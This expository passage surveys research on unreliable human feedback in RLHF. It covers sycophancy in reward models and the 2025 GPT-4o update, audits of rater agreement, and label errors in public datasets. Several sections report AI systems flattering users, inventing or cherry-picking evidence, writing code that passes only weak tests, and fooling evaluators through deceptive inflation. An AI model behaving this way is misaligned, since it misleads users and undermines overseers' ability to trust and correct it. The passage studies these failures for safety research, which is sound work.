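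One study tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with the user. The prompts were factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, was at least as prone to this as the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

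The researchers then drew several answers from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and more likely to correct the user on the other prompts. Both effects were in the predicted direction, but this was a fairly easy test because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The instructions for writing agreeing answers may also have made them warmer or more assertive, so the reward models may have preferred them partly for their style.

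To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the flattery example it comes to 1.39 points, which exactly cancels the raters' bias, so a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Of all the policies that don't become more sycophantic, the resulting one is provably the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

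The proposal remains theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among finished answers. The proposal is difficult to apply because someone has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and a detector has to recognise even implied agreement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

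### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

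The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

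Like the training, the checks before release failed to account for sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured it. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. Adding more users to the trial would only have made that response more certain, much as adding raters does in the flattery example.

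This is the clearest case of shared rater errors in a widely used product. Users rated answers to their own prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues suspect is worst. But the case can't confirm their conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that would separate the effect of the ratings from the rest.

### Evaluators who are short of time

People approve flattering answers because they like them, but they can also approve wrong answers because they don't notice the mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes such mistakes harder to notice.

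The researchers trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they had noticed that their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

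They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and ten students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
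|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip. If about half the answers were correct, their J would have fallen from about +0.14 to −0.17, so further training on their verdicts would have made the model less accurate. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests.

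In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious flaws in the original study, which had looked like strong evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. During training, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the stories. In a rerun of the original set-up with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

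A policy that can't find out the right answer can raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again in the new set-up, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must also have depended on the older model or on how it was prompted.

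According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators often can't read everything either. That is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but a developer would hardly want to hide it from the model that has to answer. The critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the trials with people. In the programming tasks, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder flaw that may not explain the whole result.

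The evaluators made real mistakes, whatever caused the model's behaviour, so Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can make hurried people less accurate than chance. They are weak evidence that a properly built training process would produce such answers. Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites suggests that weak tests need not make programs much less correct, although no people judged those programs.

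### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

Giving evaluators more time doesn't help if they can't see the evidence they need. In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and people approved because it looked like a grasp. Another evaluator watching the same video would add little, because they could make the same mistake. Video from a second camera would show whether the hand was holding the ball.

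Scott Emmons and his colleagues analysed such cases mathematically, and he explains their main theorem in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. They assume that evaluators score behaviour by what they believe happened, and that training finds the policy with the highest score. That policy is then either also the best by the evaluators' real standards or has at least one of two faults.

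The first fault is deceptive inflation, in which a policy gets a higher score by making evaluators overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's. A programming agent might do this by hiding error messages. Emmons compares it to a child who sweeps the dirt under the sofa. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, since a policy can learn whatever earns approval through trial and error.

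Emmons calls the second fault overjustification. The policy corrects evaluators who would otherwise underestimate its work, but does the task less well in the process. In his example, a child cleaning the house keeps carrying the broom past the parents' television to show that work is under way. An agent that fills the screen with unwanted progress reports would be similar. Evaluators get a more accurate view of the work, but the displays take up their time and annoy them.

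Emmons's theorem concerns the end point of ideal training, so we can't use it to predict how far a real model will go towards either fault. It does show that raters who report exactly what they believe can still reward the wrong behaviour.

One possible remedy is to work out what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest crediting the approval to the behaviour the person thought they saw. If someone approves because the hand seems to be holding the ball, training should reward grasping instead of hovering, since the approval is a correct label for grasping.

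Inferring an evaluator's values from flawed feedback requires knowing when the evaluator was mistaken, and about what. Lang and Forré prove that, with an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, feedback reveals the evaluator's values completely if those beliefs cover enough different combinations of features. If two features always appear together in what the evaluator sees, approval can't show which one the evaluator likes. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help represent people's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

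### Using comparisons to repair the training examples

Raters' choices may also do less damage if developers use them differently. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied the two usual stages of training after a language model has learned from large amounts of text, in which the model first imitates example answers and then learns from comparisons. They made both the examples and the comparisons unreliable.

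In most of their experiments, a small language model wrote the example answers in place of a human expert, and a second version of the model compared answers. The model's errors come from faulty reasoning, so they tend to recur on similar problems, unlike errors that researchers introduce by reversing labels at random. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

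Training larger models to imitate a small model's answers worked fairly well. They became more accurate than the small model, though they remained far less accurate than models trained on correct examples. Then training them with DPO on the small model's comparisons brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made them worse. DPO did improve them when the comparisons were perfect.

The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the example answers instead of training the model on the comparisons directly. Each round has five steps:

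1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the evaluator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the evaluator prefers the new one, up to a limit of 15% of the examples.
5. Train a fresh model on the updated examples.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model as its supervisor.

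| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO had worked well against random reversals in the film-review experiment, but here it did no better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that it failed because these errors were systematic, although the flawed example answers may also have contributed.

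More feedback didn't help DPO either. After one round, accuracy was 36% when DPO used only the 15% of comparisons the supervisor was most confident about, and 32% when it used all of them.

Ye and colleagues blame DPO's failure on a tradeoff in setting the drift penalty. A weak penalty let the model learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples. Label refinement avoids this by training a fresh model each round. A wrong comparison can leave one bad example in the training data or add one, but no policy can search for answers that the evaluator wrongly prefers.

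The comparisons still have to be right more than half the time for the examples to improve. In the flattery example, raters would replace plain correct answers with flattering wrong ones, and the method would spread that error through the dataset. Feedback was essential, because replacing old answers with new ones without asking the evaluator made the models worse on every task.

The researchers repeated the comparison with people, using a model with 70 billion parameters. Online workers wrote 1,000 example answers, with one to two minutes for each. They made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, with at most a minute to compare two answers. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

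Label refinement improved the model faster and more consistently than DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO also helped at first. With a weak penalty the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a strong one it improved slowly. Ye and colleagues say that this looked more like their simulations with reliable comparisons, probably because people could still compare everyday answers fairly well in under a minute. Preference training therefore failed completely only with simulated supervisors. The trial with people supports only the conclusion that the same number of human comparisons helped more when used to repair the examples than when used for DPO.

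### Will errors average out, or will models learn them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that raters' errors are regular enough to describe briefly and predict, so a system that learns to predict their ratings well must also learn their errors. If the system is also very good at getting high ratings, it will seek out cases where raters are wrong. He expects this to be fatal if the system is powerful enough.

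Others expect training to tolerate rating errors better. They cite Rolnick and colleagues' image classifiers, which learned from mostly random labels, and ask why biased ratings should cause severe harm instead of a small loss of quality.

That result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument, because the right label was still more common than any single wrong one. In the flattery example, the wrong choice is four times as common as the right one on the pairs that matter, and a model that can recognise those pairs will learn to make the wrong choice. Egashira and colleagues planted flaws that drove accuracy almost to zero when models could trigger them, which shows how quickly a regular error can come to dominate a model's behaviour. The evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that models can learn regular errors.

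A better argument for optimism is that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and training on ratings only adjusts them. The drift penalty prevents a model from moving to completely alien behaviour just because raters would approve of it.

The penalty is much less effective against ordinary sycophancy, because a model doesn't have to change much to become sycophantic. By the usual measure of drift, going from agreeing 20% of the time to 80% moves a model about as far as always choosing the highest-scoring of five answers from the starting model. Ye and colleagues also found that a penalty strong enough to prevent harm blocked much of the useful change.

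Another disagreement is about whether a model trained on flawed teaching learns to imitate the teacher, mistakes included, or works out what the teacher was aiming at. Ye and colleagues' imitation results partly support both views. The models became more accurate than their supervisor, so they didn't pick up some of its mistakes, even though those mistakes were systematic. But they remained far less accurate than correct examples would have made them, so they still picked up many of the mistakes.

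Shapira and colleagues found that reward models trained on human choices favoured the truth on 60–70% of prompts in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. This suggests that human feedback does not simply teach models to please people. But on a large minority of prompts, stronger training would make the model less truthful.

None of this tests Yudkowsky's prediction of catastrophe. Optimists sometimes note that language models can describe bribing or threatening a rater, yet don't seem to do it during training. Others usually reply that empty promises and threats rarely work on raters, so training is unlikely to reinforce them, while subtler tricks may work better. Wen and colleagues' trial seemed to show models learning such tricks through ordinary training, but flaws in its set-up leave this uncertain. A better test would give models of increasing ability all the information needed to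 answer correctly, train them on feedback from the same evaluators, and measure whether those evaluators approve more of the wrong answers as the models improve.

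## Audits of how reliable expert feedback is in practice

Developers rarely know how often their experts are right, because checking requires a set of trusted answers. It is much easier to measure how often two experts give the same label. Under some strong assumptions, developers can use this agreement rate to estimate how reliable the experts are, and so roughly how far real feedback is from chance.

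### From agreement to reliability

Suppose two doctors judge the same pairs of answers. Each is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate, a, is:

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 63% therefore implies a reliability of about 76%, and 73% implies about 84%. Reliability is higher than agreement because a mistake by either doctor usually makes them disagree. The last column of the table applies the multiplier for random errors, 1/(1 − 2ε)², which here equals 1/(2a − 1).

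| Agreement | Implied reliability | Labels needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 10 times |
| 63% | 76% | 3.8 times |
| 73% | 84% | 2.2 times |
| 81% | 89% | 1.6 times |

The equation has a second solution, 1 − q. Doctors who are right only 24% of the time would also agree 63% of the time, so agreement can't show whether they do better or worse than chance.

Shared errors make raters seem more reliable than they are. For example, doctors who are right 90% of the time on most questions, but only 10% of the time on the quarter where a popular belief misleads them, are right 70% of the time overall. They agree with each other 82% of the time on both kinds of question, so the formula that estimates reliability from agreement puts theirs at 90%.

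Raters with different standards look worse than they are, because the formula counts the resulting disagreements as error. If one doctor prefers cautious answers and the other prefers brief ones, they may often disagree without either making a mistake by their own standard.

With three raters, developers don't have to assume that all are equally reliable. If two raters have reliabilities q₁ and q₂ and agree on a fraction a of cases, then 2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown reliabilities. If Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cat 58%, and Ben and Cat 56%, then the reliabilities of Ann, Ben and Cat are either 90%, 80% and 60% or 10%, 20% and 40%, respectively.

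Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a more elaborate version of this idea. For each possible true preference (A, B or a tie), their method estimates how often each rater votes for A, B or a tie. It then uses those estimates to infer the true preferences, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Pairs on which reliable raters agree count for more in training. This weighting makes sense when errors are random, but it also gives high weight to pairs on which raters share a misconception.

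### Agreement rates in published work

Few developers publish the figures needed for this calculation. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review of the field and notes that most major RLHF papers leave out agreement statistics.

*RRHF* (2023), a paper on a training method, reports agreement between crowd workers who evaluated its results in April 2023. On 30 shared pairs, two workers gave the same label 57.7% of the time and did not contradict each other 84.4% of the time. The gap is presumably due to pairs that only one worker called a tie. The workers therefore agreed at most 79% of the time when both picked a winner.

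The error rates of 19% to 37% that Gao and colleagues cite for crowd workers are probably disagreement rates. They come from a 2023 paper on MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites what appears to be the same paper as finding that people agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, which fits a disagreement rate of 19%. If the figures are disagreement rates, the formula puts a single worker's error rate at 11% to 25%.

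The best-known figure for experts comes from OpenAI's 2025 paper on HealthBench, a medical test in which graders check chatbot responses against written criteria. Physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, which implies a reliability of 66% to 85%.

These estimates are all well above one half, provided that most raters do better than chance. If the errors were random, they would make training less efficient but would not reverse what the model learns.

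### Physicians grading against written criteria

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench grades from 186 physicians, who decided whether a response met a criterion. Most of the 29,511 cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The resulting agreement rate of 77.5% would imply a reliability of 87%.

That figure may be too high, because the physicians approved 77% of the time. Two people approving at random that often would agree 65% of the time, and the formula would give them a reliability of 77% even though their J is zero. The physicians' agreement was only about 36% of the way from 65% to perfect agreement.

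The same data fit very different graders. Physicians who are right 87% of the time on good and bad responses alike have a J of 0.74. But suppose 55% of the responses meet the physicians' criterion, and the physicians approve all of those and about half of the rest. They would produce the same agreement and approval rates with a J of only 0.51. Both values are well above zero, but the second group would miss about half of the failures.

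Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences in strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still have differed in reliability, since a careless physician can approve the usual share of responses.

When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times as high as for prompts without uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself didn't change the odds. Developers could therefore prevent some disagreements by giving graders the missing facts, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

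### Three psychiatrists and a negative statistic

In a study that first appeared in January 2026, Jafari and colleagues found much weaker agreement in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and potential harm, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale.

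The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a chatbot states its limits, to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556.

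Even when raters aren't guessing, intraclass correlation can be low because one rater is consistently stricter than another, or because the responses are so alike that there is little real variation to detect. Both probably happened here. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average rating of 4.19, and the strictest gave 3.64. On the two harm factors, the strictest psychiatrist averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so most of those ratings must have been near the top of the scale.

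The paper is inconsistent about what those high harm scores mean. It describes 5 as the best score on the scale, but when reporting results it treats higher harm scores as more harmful. Anyone training a model on these ratings would have to find out which reading is correct, because the wrong one would reverse every harm label.

Raters disagreed unusually strongly on the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 points for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Responses that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than either suicide or self-harm, although the abstract singles out only those two.

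The researchers also used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with what one would get by shuffling the same ratings at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement after shuffling)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when raters agree no better than shuffled ratings would. For the boundaries factor it was −0.203, so the psychiatrists' ratings of the same response differed about 20% more than shuffled ratings would. Alpha for three other factors was slightly below zero, but too close to distinguish from it.

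A negative alpha means that ratings of the same response are further apart than ratings paired at random, which doesn't imply that the raters' accuracy is below chance. Suppose a strict rater gives equal numbers of responses a 1, a 2 and a 3, and a lenient rater always adds two points. They rank the responses identically and would never pick opposite winners in a comparison. But if disagreement is measured by the squared gap between ratings, the gap of two points gives 4 for every response, while the average after shuffling all the ratings is 3.33, so alpha is −0.2.

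Similarly, on boundaries, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while the most lenient used 3, 4 and 5. The intraclass correlation for this factor was low but positive, so the psychiatrists tended slightly to rate the same responses higher. The strictest psychiatrist's scores therefore contained very little information about which responses were better, but there is no sign that they favored worse ones.

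In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said the chatbot had to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional to get a high score. The lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to provide therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion can't resolve such differences, because they reflect legitimate clinical philosophies, and that an average of the scores doesn't represent any expert's judgement.

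They are right about the average, but their argument about boundaries is less convincing. A developer could write either rule into the instructions, and most raters could then apply it consistently, though choosing between the rules would still be a value judgement. Asking raters for comparisons instead of scores would also remove constant differences in strictness, but the study didn't test this. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common such disagreement is.

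### Mistakes in public preference data

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. They scored both answers in each pair with eight reward models and counted how many models gave the human-preferred answer the higher score.

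| Reward models siding with the label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee disagreed with the label in almost 26% of pairs. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the label favoured an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

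Three people then relabelled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. Of the labels that both the whole committee and a majority of these people rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to simple mistakes. In many harmlessness pairs, the problem was instead that both answers were bad. The original labellers had to pick one anyway, so their choice is weak evidence of what a good answer would be.

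A committee of models is useful for finding suspicious labels, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose its majority vote is wrong on 10% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the human errors. An overall conflict rate of 26% then implies that about 20% of the human labels are wrong. If the committee is instead wrong on 20% of pairs, only about 10% of the human labels are wrong. Mistakes that the models share with people don't show up as conflicts.

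The eight models' judgments are also not independent, since developers often train models on similar data. If each model were independently right 80% of the time, all eight would be wrong together on fewer than three pairs in a million. Even so, at least one model disagreed with the rest on 56% of pairs.

Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the data and trained Llama-3-8B on it. The resulting model won or tied 77% of its comparisons with a version trained on the original data. This supports the audit, but GPT-4 judged the comparisons and also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, which developers commonly use to train such reward models. GPT-4's judgments and the committee's scores may therefore reflect some of the same preferences.

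In 2026, Pan and colleagues estimated a higher error rate of 39% for the labels in Anthropic-HH. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The same method gave 48% for SHP, another set of human preferences, but only 3.6% for HelpSteer, in which people rate answers one at a time.

The high figures may come from a mismatch between the method and the data. Cleanlab checked 321,600 labels in Anthropic-HH, about twice the number of pairs, so it probably checked each answer separately. But the labellers had said only which of two answers was better, so a poor answer that beat a worse one would look like a labelling mistake.

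The formula for measured error gives another reason to doubt these estimates. If 39% of the human labels in Anthropic-HH were random errors, even a perfect model could match only 61% of the labels, but Gao and colleagues list a language model that matched about 72%. For SHP, Pan's estimate would allow a match of only 52%, but reward models reached about 74%. Random errors can therefore affect at most about 28% of labels in Anthropic-HH and 26% in SHP. This limit doesn't apply to systematic errors, because a model can learn to predict them.

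### Raters who use AI, and one who picked the worst answers

Some labels collected as human feedback may come from AI. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do their work. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter. Another said such AI use happened "all the time". Cox doesn't estimate how many labels were affected.

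Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast answers. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software, which they describe as unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task.

If raters use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and agreement will rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose every rater is right 75% of the time and works independently, so that two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs. If half of them start copying a chatbot that is also right 75% of the time, agreement rises to 72% and the formula's estimate of their reliability rises to 83%, although they are still right 75% of the time.

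Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and felt guilty about it. The contractor either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Someone who did each half the time, and could always tell which of two outputs was worse, would be right only 25% of the time, making them an opposed expert.

The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That is probably correct if everyone judges a similar mix of pairs. One rater in 300 who always picks the worse answer adds at most a third of a percentage point to the error rate. The same person could do much more damage as one of three specialists on a narrow subject.

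### Ways to check a rater

The table compares four ways to check reliability. Only planted questions and later outcomes can detect a whole group that is below chance.

| Check | Errors that raters share | One rater below chance | Most raters below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | missed | detected if most others are reliable | missed |
| Repeat judgements by the same rater | missed | missed | missed |
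| Planted questions with known answers | detected if the questions cover them | detected | detected |
| Later outcomes | detected | detected with enough cases | detected with enough cases |

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the first method, scoring each of three senior physicians against the shared verdict of the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. This can expose a physician who is unusually careless or who tends to give the opposite verdict. But if the other two share a misconception, the physician who is right gets the worst score.

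Repeat judgements expose only random errors, so a rater who always prefers the worse answer passes perfectly.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected people's judgements of answers in two formats, individual ratings and direct comparisons. The two formats gave conflicting preferences for about 60% of the feedback. Many of these conflicts were probably between a tie and a winner, because people called the answers equal in 31% of comparisons and 41% of ratings. But if those count as conflicts, two unrelated sets of judgements with as many ties would conflict about 67% of the time, which is not much more than the observed rate. The preferences people expressed therefore depended heavily on the format.

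Developers can measure raters' accuracy directly by planting questions with known answers in the raters' ordinary work, without telling them which ones are tests. If the person who wrote the answers shares the raters' misconception, the raters' wrong answers will be marked correct. Planted questions also tend to be clear-cut, which makes raters look more reliable than they are on difficult pairs.

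The choice of questions matters as much as the number. Raters might be right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 20% of the time when the worse answer flatters the user. A random set of 50 planted pairs would contain about five with flattery, and the raters' typical score of 83% would look fine. With 20 planted pairs that all contain flattery, the raters would typically get four right. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so the test would show that the raters do worse than chance on flattery.

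Expert predictions can be checked against outcomes even when no expert knows the right answer. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies which found that clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, and one of their psychiatrists put the accuracy at 54%. Clinicians could agree closely about who is at risk and still be that inaccurate.

But checking ratings against outcomes is slow. It takes about 600 cases to distinguish 54% accuracy from guessing, and the same psychiatrist pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. By the time the outcomes were known, a developer would have finished training the model on the original ratings.
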